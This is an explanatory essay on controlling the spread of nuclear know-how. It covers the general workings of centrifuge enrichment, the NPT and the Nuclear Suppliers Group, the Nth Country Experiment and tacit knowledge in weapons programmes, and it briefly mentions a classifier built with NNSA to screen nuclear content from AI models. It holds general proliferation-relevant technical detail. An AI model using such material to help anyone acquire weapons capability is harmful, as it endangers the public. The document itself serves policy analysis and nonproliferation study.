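# Controlling the spread of nuclear know-how: technical data, assistance, foreign scientists and electronic transfers

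## What intangible nuclear technology transfer is

Intangible technology transfer is the passing of controlled knowledge by speech, training, e-mail, download or the movement of people, with no goods crossing a border. In the nuclear field, governments worry mostly about knowledge of how to make the explosive material for a bomb, and less about knowledge of how to build the bomb itself. For decades, supplier governments have required permission for shipments of reactors and enrichment machines. But an engineer who teaches a foreign colleague to build an enrichment machine may help a weapons programme more than a shipment would, because the colleague can then make as many as the programme needs.

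Nuclear know-how is hard to control because the courses, visits and manuals that convey it are also used in nuclear power, medicine and agriculture, and most people who use them have no interest in weapons.

### What a weapons programme needs

A state that wants a nuclear weapon needs fissile material (the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that explodes), a workable design, and people and workshops able to produce both. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, rated producing fissile material as the most difficult part of the work in *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), ahead of assembling the weapon and fitting it to an aircraft or missile.

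A nuclear weapon needs only a small amount of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, but both are hard to obtain. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants around the world, treats 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one weapon. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot, and the two behave so similarly in chemical reactions that they cannot be separated chemically. Plutonium is made in a reactor by irradiating uranium-238, and must then be extracted from the radioactive spent fuel in a chemical plant, a step called reprocessing.

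The Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme of the Second World War, spent far more on producing nuclear material than on designing the bombs. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending to the end of 1945 at about $1.19 billion for Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium, and $390 million for Hanford, which made plutonium. Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the bombs, cost $74 million, less than a twentieth of the other two together. These sums reflect concrete, electricity and labour more than intellectual difficulty. They also include the cost of building separate plants at Oak Ridge for three enrichment methods, because the project's leaders could not tell in advance which would work. A later programme that already knows can avoid most of that extra cost.

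Design is a lesser obstacle. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that the basic principles had been common knowledge for decades and were beyond control, and that a dedicated research programme could work out the engineering details that remain secret. A competent designer could be confident in a simple fission weapon without a nuclear test. The agency still considered expertise a key ingredient, and thought experienced designers from an established nuclear power could speed up a newcomer considerably, mainly by steering it away from designs that do not work.

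### How a gas centrifuge works

Most enrichment today uses the gas centrifuge, and much of the history of nuclear know-how concerns this machine. *How a Centrifuge Works*, by Oelrich and Barzashka, explains the process. Operators combine uranium with fluorine to make uranium hexafluoride, which turns to gas when warmed. They feed the gas into a tube, the rotor, that may spin at more than 60,000 revolutions a minute. The spin presses the gas against the wall, much as gravity presses the atmosphere against the ground, and the heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, concentrate there slightly more than the lighter ones, which contain uranium-235. Heating one end of the rotor makes the gas circulate, in one direction along the wall and in the other along the centre, which carries the lighter molecules towards one end and the heavier ones towards the other. Pipes then draw off one stream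 slightly richer in uranium-235 and another slightly poorer in it.

A single centrifuge processes little gas and enriches it only slightly. Operators therefore run many in parallel as a stage and feed their output into the next stage. The whole arrangement, called a cascade, can have anywhere from a few stages to more than twenty. Supplying one large power reactor may take several thousand centrifuges of moderate performance.

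The same machines can make material for a bomb. Fuel for a typical reactor contains 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235. NTI, a US non-profit organisation, gives 20 per cent as the threshold for highly enriched uranium and more than 90 per cent as the usual definition of weapon-grade. Most of the work of enriching uranium to 90 per cent comes before it reaches 4 per cent. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, and at 4 per cent only 24 remain, so a plant making reactor fuel has already removed more than four-fifths of the unwanted isotope. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons* therefore describes going from reactor fuel to 90 per cent as the easier and quicker step. Oelrich and Barzashka add that a single large power plant may need ten times as much separation work each year as one uranium bomb. Even a modest commercial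 enrichment plant therefore has a considerable weapons capacity.

The principle is simple, but the manufacturing is difficult. The rotor needs a material that is strong for its weight, very precise balance, bearings with almost no friction, and parts that resist a highly corrosive gas.

Analysts disagree about how high a barrier this still is. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign assistance, citing the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and formerly secret American and British government studies. In a passage that appears in the blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), he compares the wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, which had some 12,000 workers and forty-four acres under one roof, with a centrifuge plant big enough for one bomb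 a year. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build the centrifuge plant, which would fit in a high-school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and cost, in 2014, perhaps as little as $20 million. If Kemp is right, denying knowledge to a determined state can at best delay it, and he concludes that governments may have to address the motives for wanting a bomb instead. A delay can still be worthwhile, and its length depends on the form in which the knowledge is transferred.

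### Documents, people and files

Nuclear know-how spreads through documents, electronic files and people. Export-control rules group documents and files together as technical data, such as blueprints, formulae, specifications and manuals. Technical assistance is what people pass on in person, including instruction, training, working knowledge and consulting.

A report alone can help a nuclear programme. In 1960 the engineer Gernot Zippe wrote down the specifications of a centrifuge, and Iraqi scientists later used them in their own centrifuge work (Carrigan, 2007, *Learning to build the bomb*).

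Carrigan's main example of transfer through people is South Africa. In the 1960s its Atomic Energy Board sent young scientists to foreign nuclear laboratories, some of them under Atoms for Peace, an American programme for sharing civil nuclear technology. Five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and at least one of them, J. W. de Villiers, later headed the Board. Most of the training concerned peaceful technology, and the hosts gave it willingly. South Africa went on to build nuclear weapons, which it dismantled in the early 1990s. She finds the same pattern of early training abroad in almost every successful nuclear programme.

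*Intangible Threats* (Montiel, 2025) gives an aerospace example of technology transfer through files. Jonathan Yet Wing Soong transferred specialised aeronautics software to a Beijing university with ties to China's military. Someone could transfer centrifuge drawings the same way.

Customs officers inspect goods and the papers that declare them, but these transfers give them little to inspect. An officer might find a printed report in a suitcase, but it looks like any other paper, and its owner can copy it and leave the original at home. A returning student shows a passport, and a file sent electronically never reaches the border post. The Council of the European Union's *Export controls on transfers of software and technology by intangible means* (2005) acknowledges that customs cannot physically monitor such transfers and that control therefore depends more on companies' own compliance.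 The European regulation then in force, since replaced, did not cover knowledge that people carried across a border in their heads, which member states had to deal with under a separate instrument.

Documents and files can hold only explicit knowledge, while people can also carry tacit knowledge. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, whose definitions Carrigan uses, call knowledge explicit if people can put it into words or symbols and so store, copy and send it impersonally. Tacit knowledge has not been formulated in that way, and perhaps cannot be. People gain it through practice or by working beside someone who already has it.

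One small example comes from Iran's centrifuge programme. The Iranians had the materials and plenty of information, but a significant number of their machines went out of balance and "turned to powder", in the words of the head of the country's atomic energy organisation. The engineers eventually found that technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands, and the traces of sweat and skin they left were enough to unbalance the rotor. An experienced centrifuge builder could have told them to wear fabric gloves. Carrigan estimates that learning this for themselves lost the Iranians a number of machines and probably some weeks.

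Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, argues that inventions typically spread as devices or instructions without the accompanying tacit knowledge, which limits what recipients can do with them. Even the centrifuge plans that the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole in Europe were incomplete. Stewart (2016), in *Examining intangible controls*, similarly concluded after about ten case studies, few of them nuclear, that explicit knowledge alone is not enough to produce an item of concern. He would still control weapon designs, because a recipient with some skill or outside help might quickly find and correct their flaws.

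### Who makes the rules

Governments use a few standard instruments. Under classification, the state marks information as secret and punishes anyone who passes it to a person without clearance. An export licence is a government's permission to send a listed item, or the technology for it, to a recipient abroad. A catch-all control extends the licence requirement to unlisted items that may be intended for a nuclear weapons programme. Safeguards are the IAEA's system of accounting, seals, cameras and inspections for checking that declared nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Inspectors cannot account for what an engineer has learned in the same way. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment thought that secret production in home-built plants was probably a greater danger than the diversion of material from inspected plants, and a secret plant depends on know-how from the start.

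The international rules begin with the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, whose text is available from UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office. Article III.2 forbids parties to provide fissile material, or "equipment or material especially designed or prepared" for making it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the nuclear material involved is under safeguards. It does not cover knowledge. Other articles fill part of this gap. Article I forbids the nuclear-weapon states to assist anyone else "in any way" to make a bomb, and Article II forbids the other parties to seek or receive such assistance. But Article I binds only the nuclear-weapon states, so neither it nor Article III.2 prohibits a party without weapons from teaching another how to enrich uranium if both describe the purpose as peaceful.

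Article IV does mention information, but it promotes sharing rather than restricting it, since the parties undertake to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information for peaceful uses. *Non-proliferation, nuclear technology and peaceful uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025) describes the resulting dispute. Developing states regularly argue that export controls infringe a right the treaty gives them. The United States replies that the right is conditional and that a supplier may first judge whether a transfer fits the treaty's non-proliferation aims. France has in the past argued that the right covers only non-sensitive items. China, itself a member of the main suppliers' group, has taken the complaint to the UN General Assembly, which adopted resolutions on it in 2021, 2022 and 2024 with increasing support.

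That suppliers' group was formed in response to India's nuclear explosion of 1974, which demonstrated that a state could misuse technology it had received for peaceful purposes. Seven governments (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan) met in London in 1975 to discuss their conditions of sale. By the group's own account (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026), more governments joined the talks, and in 1978 it published guidelines with a Trigger List of items made especially for nuclear use, together with the technology for them. An older committee of suppliers had limited its list to what Article III.2 covers. The new group was then inactive until 1991, when it resumed work because of evidence that Iraq, a party to the treaty, had been buying ordinary industrial equipment to build listed items for itself. It added a dual-use list in 1992, for items with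 both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, and a catch-all provision in 2004.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 participating governments, decides by consensus, and has no formal secretariat or general budget. Its guidelines are not legally binding, and it does not decide collectively on licences. The group's *Good Practices* include a paper on controlling intangible transfers, which the members endorsed at Cape Town in July 2025.

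National laws make controls on nuclear transfers binding. Since 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 has obliged every state to have effective domestic controls against the spread of nuclear weapons, but each government writes and enforces its own. The United States divides the work among three agencies, according to *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a leaflet from its Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC licenses nuclear equipment and material, the Department of Commerce handles dual-use items, and the Department of Energy regulates unclassified nuclear technology and assistance under a rule known as Part 810. An American firm that sells reactor equipment and also trains the customer's engineers therefore answers to the NRC for the equipment and to the Department of Energy for the training.

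### The tasks of a government

A government that wants to stop nuclear know-how from spreading by these routes has a series of tasks, roughly in this order:

1. Judge which knowledge matters: whether published physics is already enough to design a bomb, and how much a programme has to learn from people rather than documents.
2. Define the technology to be controlled, in words that an exporter and a court can apply.
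3. Decide what stays secret and what scientists may publish.
4. Guard designs inside the companies that hold them.
5. License technical assistance to other countries.
6. Screen foreign staff, students and visiting scientists at home, where a conversation in a laboratory may count in law as an export.
7. Control files, e-mail and remote access.
8. Keep weapons specialists from selling their skills, above all when their jobs disappear.
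9. Decide whether to act against foreign scientists who already have the knowledge, by sanctions or, as has happened, by killing them.
10. Measure whether help, or its denial, changes who gets the bomb.

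## Can a bomb be designed from published physics? The Nth Country Experiment

A government that keeps weapon designs secret needs to know whether the secrecy still hinders anyone. To find out, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons for the civilian US Atomic Energy Commission, had a few young physicists design an atomic bomb from published sources alone between 1964 and 1967. They finished after about three person-years of work, and the laboratory called the result a success. Most of the technical record is still secret, and historians and journalists disagree about how much the experiment proved.

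The experiment's name comes from American intelligence analysts, who had first asked which state would be the fourth to build a bomb. After France tested one in 1960, they began to speak of the "Nth country" because they could not tell how many more would follow. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers in the 1970s. Historians still know little about why Livermore's managers decided to run the experiment, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a Washington research institute that published newly declassified papers about it.

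The laboratory's account is a heavily censored report edited by James Frank, one of its veteran weapon designers. Frank (1967), in *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*, describes two problems for a nation that wants a small stockpile: making the plutonium or enriched uranium, and designing the weapon. The experiment dealt only with design. Under its operating rules, the aim was to find out whether "a few well trained people" could design a credible nuclear explosive with modest effort and no contact with classified information. The explosion had to be "militarily significant", but nobody gave the designers a figure for its size. They knew only that a small number of the weapons should noticeably affect a small nation's foreign relations.

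### The designers and the rules

In May 1964 the laboratory chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished doctorates in physics and held one-year research appointments. They agreed to work on the design half-time. A year was too short, so the laboratory reappointed them for a second year. In March 1965 Robert Selden, an Army officer with a new doctorate, joined them full time. Pipkorn left the project in 1966 when he became a regular staff member, and Dobson and Selden finished it.

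None of the three had worked on anything close to weapons. Dobson had studied radioactive decay, Pipkorn solid materials and Selden liquid helium. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics, while Selden had taken one for a semester and attended a three-hour Army presentation on the effects of nuclear weapons. Before his job interview, Selden tried to recall everything he had learned about nuclear physics, and he thought it strange that the interviewer did not mind how little it was.

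The designers could use any unclassified source as long as they recorded it, but they could not use classified papers or discuss the project with the weapon designers working around them. They still needed security clearances, because American law treats weapon design information as secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person used only library books.

A committee of laboratory staff played the part of the country's supporting laboratories. To get a calculation or an experimental result, the designers had to send the committee a written request stating the problem and the conditions for solving it, through a single contact, A. J. Hudgins. Laboratory specialists worked out the answer and returned it in writing. They were supposed to base any experiments on techniques in the open literature, and they shared the results of their calculations but not the computer codes. Some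 of the tests never physically took place, and the project's chronology lists one component, and later the whole bomb, as tested "hypothetically".

The committee insisted on communicating with the designers in writing because a designer might have learned from a raised eyebrow that an idea was good. It also answered only the questions they asked. In Dobson, Selden and Frank (1969), *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment*, Frank compares the committee to a New Englander who tells a tourist that the road goes to Boston without mentioning that the tourist is driving the other way.

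These precautions could not completely isolate the designers, since they worked inside a weapons laboratory. Dobson and Selden kept a list of possible leaks. They had speculated about a paperweight on a colleague's desk, but never learned what it was because they did not want to ask. Another colleague started to tell Dobson what was surprising about thermonuclear weapons, and Dobson cut him off and left. They observed that such remarks would have meant nothing from someone who knew no secrets. The leaks that are still legible look minor, but government reviewers have blacked out others, so outsiders cannot be sure how well the experiment kept out secret information.

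### The design and the laboratory's verdict

The designers chose a plutonium implosion weapon, the type dropped on Nagasaki, over the simpler uranium gun type dropped on Hiroshima. Their imaginary country's treasury would pay for only one of the two materials. They thought plutonium was the better long-term investment and implosion would be easier to improve on later, and admitted that they also found implosion a more appealing problem. F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, two Livermore physicists who reviewed the design, remarked that a real government might care more about quick results than about an appealing problem. The designers believed they could have submitted a gun design much sooner. A country that had the uranium and was content with the simpler weapon would therefore have needed less than the three person-years this design took.

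They had a complete first design by December 1965. They then decided they needed further calculations, which they expected to take "a month or two" but which occupied much of the following year. They wrote afterwards that they would have handed in the earlier version if they had known how long these would take. They submitted the final design in September 1966 and a full report in December.

According to Frank's report, Dobson gave a quarter of his time to the project and Pipkorn half up to the end of 1965, and Selden worked full time for the last six months or so of that period. In 1966 Dobson gave half his time and Selden all of it. Frank later told audiences that almost half of the total effort had gone into the final report and other documentation. The bomb would have been too big for a missile, but an aircraft or a truck could have carried it.

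In April 1967 the laboratory "tested" the design by calculation. The committee gave the designers a small party with a cake inscribed "Welcome to the Club". Dobson and Selden then spent more than a year briefing officials at the Central Intelligence Agency, Los Alamos and elsewhere, in the style of a television news programme. Frank introduced them by saying that two facts about the experiment were unclassified: the designers had used only unclassified sources, and they had succeeded. The State Department's Robert Fulton, inviting colleagues to one of these sessions, also called the design workable. Fulton (1967), in *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, warned of serious implications for arms control and mentioned that the physicists had been allowed to have calculations run on the laboratory's computers.

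Eby and Germain were more reserved. Livermore's detailed calculations, made with codes the designers did not have, disagreed with two of the designers' numbers. The reviewers concluded that confidence in the expected yield (the energy of the explosion) was "unwarranted". Redactions hide which two numbers these were and how far off they were.

The only public indication of the yield is a conversation that Dobson recalled to journalists more than thirty years later. After the last briefing at Livermore, Frank supposedly told the pair that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. In Dobson's account, they learned only then whether the design worked. This does not quite fit the two Livermore reports from the time, which both state that the designers received the test results soon after the test, though those results may have left out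 the yield.

### How much the result proves

Many people have read the experiment as proof that no important design secrets remain. *No Experience Necessary* (Stober, 2003) is based on interviews with the designers, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists introduced it by saying that three researchers "with no nuclear knowledge could design a working atom bomb". Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) concludes that any country with a library, machined metal and electronics could do the same, and that the limiting factor was fissile material rather than scientific know-how.

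The nuclear secrecy historian Alex Wellerstein thinks this goes well beyond the evidence. In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012), he points out that in the legible parts of the summary report, only the designers believed their bomb would work, and the reviewers doubted it. He finds Frank's remark about Hiroshima nearly meaningless without a number. He guesses that the bomb would have yielded a few kilotons at most. He does not think a crude bomb is especially hard to design, but he doubts that three new physics PhDs had enough of the right skills to design an implosion weapon and be confident that it would work.

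The papers released in 2025 indicate that Livermore as an institution accepted the design; Wellerstein could not find evidence of this in the summary report. The new evidence is Frank's statement to officials that the experiment had succeeded, the cake and Fulton's memo. The papers do not give the yield, though, and the laboratory had never put its standard for success in numbers.

Wellerstein's point about confidence still holds in light of the new documents. American and Soviet designers trusted their calculations because they had corrected them against a long series of nuclear tests. Livermore could check the postdocs' design with codes corrected in this way. A real Nth country could not have done so, and its leaders would have had to trust their physicists. Dobson and Selden nevertheless thought their fission bomb was credible without a test, and the Office of Technology Assessment later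 took a similar view of simple designs by competent people.

The designers also had help beyond published sources. The rules let them assume that "any material may be fabricated in any shape", which removed every problem of manufacture and procurement. When they asked for a calculation, first-rate specialists did it. An official at one briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done the work, and Frank suggested not. Livermore selected its researchers strictly, and these three belonged to the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. The experiment is therefore little guide to what people without such training could do, or a country whose laboratories could not have done the calculations.

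A real programme would have had it easier in other ways. Its designers would have worked full time and argued face to face with engineers and chemists. Frank thought the lack of such argument was a real handicap. The designers in the experiment reported wasting a lot of time wording their requests, and early on they put off some questions to avoid looking foolish. It is hard to say whether these handicaps outweighed the help.

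The experiment did not cover fissile material, but an appendix to the summary report estimates what it would cost. According to the National Security Archive, the reactor and processing plants for a small plutonium programme would have cost about $60 million to build, in the prices of the day. Running them would have cost about $10 million a year and employed several hundred people. The design would have been cheap by comparison, as it was in the Manhattan Project.

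Wellerstein and the enthusiasts agree that getting the material is a greater obstacle than designing the bomb. World History Encyclopedia's review of his book on nuclear secrecy, *Restricted Data*, gives his example of the Soviet programme, whose main bottleneck was finding uranium. Both sides would expect a state with good physicists and enough plutonium to get a bomb eventually, but they disagree about how quickly its designers could produce a weapon they trusted.

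### Whether any design secrets are worth keeping

The US Department of Energy evidently thinks that some published information is sensitive. When it partly declassified the summary report in 1995, it removed the conclusions about whether the design was practical and the entire bibliography, although every work the designers listed was public. Burr (2003), in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, found it difficult to fault this caution, even though his employer, the National Security Archive, exists to get such papers released. Withholding a list of public works is sensible because a newcomer has to work out which of thousands of publications matter and which are wrong, and the list would spare them much of that work. Officials at the briefings asked the designers whether any document had been particularly misleading and what they would now tell their spies to steal.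 The answers, which would help a government decide what to protect, are still secret.

The experiment also suggests where design secrecy might still matter. Dobson and Selden saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon without testing, although they acknowledged that further study might change this view. They also did not try to make their bomb small enough for a missile. A state that already has a crude fission bomb may therefore still gain a lot from another country's secrets.

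The experiment is a poor guide to what terrorists could do. Selden later thought that a group could build a bomb if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. Wellerstein replies that terrorists could do terrible damage with a much smaller explosion than Livermore asked for, and would probably not attempt a complicated implosion design.

### Published material and computing since 1967

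More information is now public, and it is easier to find. Selden described the original search as going to the library, looking under every relevant subject and stumbling across things. By the 2000s, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), he thought the internet could put terrorists "in the right ballpark".

Computing has changed even more. The designers depended on Livermore's machines, which few countries could have matched. Allison and Herzog write in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) that researchers can increasingly simulate what once took extensive human effort or full-scale tests, often with commercial or open-source tools. This weakens one objection to the strong reading, since a small country today would no longer need a weapons laboratory's computers. Better computing does less to give designers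 confidence that a weapon would work, because it does not supply the test data that the nuclear powers used to correct their codes. In 2012, Wellerstein doubted that anyone could reliably simulate a particular weapon from first principles.

Allison and Herzog expect AI to go further. They argue that large language models trained on scientific literature could guide less experienced staff through work that used to require specialists, and that in the worst case these systems might rival whole weapon design teams within a few years. They support this mostly with argument. They also model the race between concealment and detection mathematically, but they chose the starting values themselves and offer the model as an aid to thinking, not a forecast. Montgomery suggests that states may struggle to absorb the new tools. Allison and Herzog reply that AI is a general commercial product, so most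 states will already have people who can use it.

American officials are taking the possibility seriously. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear weapons stockpile, has assessed the AI company Anthropic's models for proliferation risk. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes a classifier that the company built with the agency and the national laboratories to separate worrying nuclear content from harmless content. Salem (2025) reported the project that August in *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool*. The agency would have little reason to do this if it believed that everything useful was already published, though it may simply be cautious.

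Even if design becomes easier, producing fissile material can still reveal a weapons programme, as Allison and Herzog acknowledge. Inspectors may never notice a small laboratory where a team designs and assembles a weapon, but enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel usually requires large plants or leaves traces that inspectors can detect. This is another reason for a government with limited means to prioritise guarding knowledge of how to build and run those plants over guarding basic bomb physics, which a few good physicists had largely worked out for themselves by 1966.

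## How much has to be learned from people rather than documents

The Livermore postdocs designed a bomb on paper but did not have to build it. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) asked how much further a programme can get with documents alone, and argued that making a nuclear weapon depends heavily on tacit knowledge. If they are right, a stolen design helps a newcomer less than one might expect, and a country that stopped making weapons for long enough could lose the ability to make them. Their evidence comes from the wartime history of Los Alamos, interviews with weapon designers and the experience of later programmes. The fullest version now in print is the chapter reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996).

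### What the physicists underestimated

By early 1943 American physicists understood the principle of the bomb well, and some expected the rest to be easy. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, because once there was enough plutonium it would be "easy and obvious" to put a bomb together. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, thought in May 1942 that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. That autumn the physicist John Manley planned a laboratory of 43 people, with six theorists, twelve experimentalists, twenty assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

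Some of this growth came from a decision to purify plutonium at Los Alamos instead of beside the reactors. Much of the rest was engineering that the physicists had taken for granted. They had assumed the Army or Navy could supply a gun for the simpler type of bomb, but neither made a suitable one, and the laboratory had to design and test most of it itself. In 1944 they discovered that plutonium from a reactor would not work in a gun. They turned to implosion, which involved a branch of physics that few of them knew well. The British physicist Geoffrey Taylor, who had worked in it for a long time, provided much of the physical intuition that his colleagues' formal mathematics lacked.

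This history is good evidence that making a bomb took more than nuclear physics, but weaker evidence that it took tacit knowledge, because the physicists may have lacked facts that nobody had yet measured, or knowledge that metallurgists and engineers could have written down for them. MacKenzie and Spinardi doubt that this explains everything, but they admit that historians of the project had not set out to separate tacit knowledge from knowledge that could be written down.

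### What designers could not write down

For more direct evidence, they interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, including designers at Los Alamos and Livermore, on unclassified matters only. If anyone had put the necessary knowledge into explicit form, these laboratories had. Their computer programs for simulating a weapon, known as codes, typically had between 100,000 and a million lines, but the designers said that the codes left out important physics. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if the measured energy of the explosion came within 25 per cent of it.

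Designers relied on what they called judgment, a feeling for which parts of a computer code to trust and which small changes to a weapon would matter. One of them had tried to explain it in a classified textbook but could not. Newcomers learned by working beside senior designers, who criticised their proposals. Interviewees said that someone with a background in the right areas of physics took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976.

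The factories depended on judgment too. When a part arrived with a nick or scratch, the plant sent a report to the designers, who decided whether the damage mattered. In the late 1980s Livermore's designers dealt with 150 to 200 such reports a month for each type of weapon.

The designers had an interest in saying this, because many opposed a ban on nuclear tests and the claim that only testing can train a designer's judgment supported their case. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. The laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend the codes, did not claim that codes were sufficient either. A more serious limitation is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on compact, highly refined weapons with little margin for error. A first bomb can be bigger and more tolerant of mistakes, so its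 designers may need much less of this judgment.

### How long the copies took

If documents were enough, a country that had another's design should have been able to build the bomb much faster than the country that invented it. The Soviet Union and Britain both set out to copy the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki, and both took longer than the Americans had. The approximate dates in MacKenzie and Spinardi's study give these times:

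| Programme | Start | First test | Years | Contact with earlier designers | Tried to copy a design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No |

The Soviet programme worked from documents alone. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description and diagram of the bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, was already developing his own bomb, but he and his colleagues decided that copying the American one would be safer. Officials questioned his request for 70 people, but in the end he needed many times that number. He later said that Fuchs's information did little to reduce the experimental work, and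 that his team had to do "all the same calculations and experiments". Engineering caused more trouble than nuclear physics, and the government brought in senior engineers to run it. The finished bomb still differed slightly from the American one.

Britain could draw on people as well as documents. More than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and although they had to leave their written records behind, they helped to compile a manual from memory. Fuchs contributed a great deal because he remembered the work unusually well, having reported it to Moscow, and because, unlike his colleagues, he had kept some papers. The manual was supposed to spare Britain "all the laborious Los Alamos work".

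The British could list the bomb's components and explain how it worked, but they knew much less about how to make the parts. Their knowledge of plutonium metallurgy, for example, was sketchy because no member of the British mission had worked on it. They also changed the design because they thought it unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a fully assembled bomb. In 1944 officials had planned an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff, who would work on reactors as well as weapons. By the start of 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 people, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on the weapon.

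Pakistan may be a third case of copying. American officials have said that China gave it the detailed design of a bomb China had already tested, and that Pakistan still needed several years to master implosion. One of them remarked that a cookbook does not mean that "you can make a cake on the first try". Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, cites press reports that China also supplied enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. If so, Pakistan had the plans and the material, and mainly lacked the skill. But the evidence is a handful of officials' remarks and news stories about a secret programme.

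### The case for "uninvention"

MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that nuclear weapons could, in a limited sense, be uninvented. Textbooks and drawings would survive disarmament, but judgment is lost unless people pass it on. If every country stopped designing and building weapons for perhaps two generations, no one with practical experience would be left alive. Later designers could still make a bomb from the old papers, but they would have to repeat much of the original trial and error.

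They qualified this argument in several ways. The successors would know that a bomb is possible, which the scientists of 1942 did not, and could concentrate on methods that had worked. They could also learn related skills in nuclear power stations or the conventional arms industry, and a crude weapon might be enough for their purposes. In a newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi (1995) accepted that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly, as South Africa's small programme had to some extent done. They therefore did not think that lost skill could replace control of fissile material.

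Some skill might be lost even without disarmament. The nuclear powers suspended testing for three years from 1958, and interviewees remembered that designers, especially younger ones, came to trust their computer codes more as experienced colleagues left. When testing resumed, an underground explosion showed that the designers had badly underestimated how much ageing affected some weapons in the American stockpile.

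Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, applies the idea to the whole system behind a weapon, including factories, institutions and political support as well as skills. He argues that a government can take such a system apart and make it hard to reassemble. But he concedes that a disarmed state could probably rebuild its weapons if it made this a national priority, whatever the time and cost.

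### Fogbank, a material the United States forgot how to make

The United States has itself lost the ability to make part of a nuclear weapon. Fogbank is a classified material in the W76, a warhead carried by submarine-launched missiles. When the National Nuclear Security Administration set out to refurbish the warhead, it needed new Fogbank, but the plant had closed, many of the staff who knew the process had retired, and the agency had kept few records of it.

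GAO's *NNSA and DOD Need to More Effectively Manage the Stockpile Life Extension* (2009), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, put the cost of the production problems at $69 million, about 3 per cent of the $2.1 billion that NNSA estimated it had spent on extending the lives of its warheads from 2003 to 2008. The first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late. In answers that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation published, NNSA said that it had solved the problem and that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old.

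Fogbank is less clear proof that tacit knowledge can vanish than people often suggest. The agency had kept few records, so it had lost explicit knowledge as well, and nobody can tell how much complete manuals would have helped. Bad management also explains part of the delay. The agency had recognised the risk and planned to build a new plant early, practise in an existing pilot plant and look into a substitute material. GAO found that the new plant started about a year late because its construction schedule was unrealistic, officials disagreed about safety guidelines, and the manager of the warhead programme had no authority over construction. The agency also did not use the pilot plant as planned, so it missed opportunities to improve the process before full production. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist, likewise blamed poor management in *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP* (2009).

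Fogbank therefore supports only a modest version of the uninvention thesis, because a rich state with a working weapons industry forgot how to make the material but recovered the ability at a tolerable cost.

### Skill, money or management

The same doubt applies to the timings of the early programmes. All five had to produce their own fissile material, so the dates in the table do not measure how long the design took. The Soviet Union had to build an atomic industry in a country devastated by war. Britain had less money for fissile material than the United States, and other parts of the government were reluctant to release skilled staff. The starting dates are also partly a matter of choice, since the Soviet Union had run a small project during the war. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge most of this, and say no one can use these figures to calculate how long it takes to design a bomb. The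 difference between three years and four is too small to prove anything about tacit knowledge.

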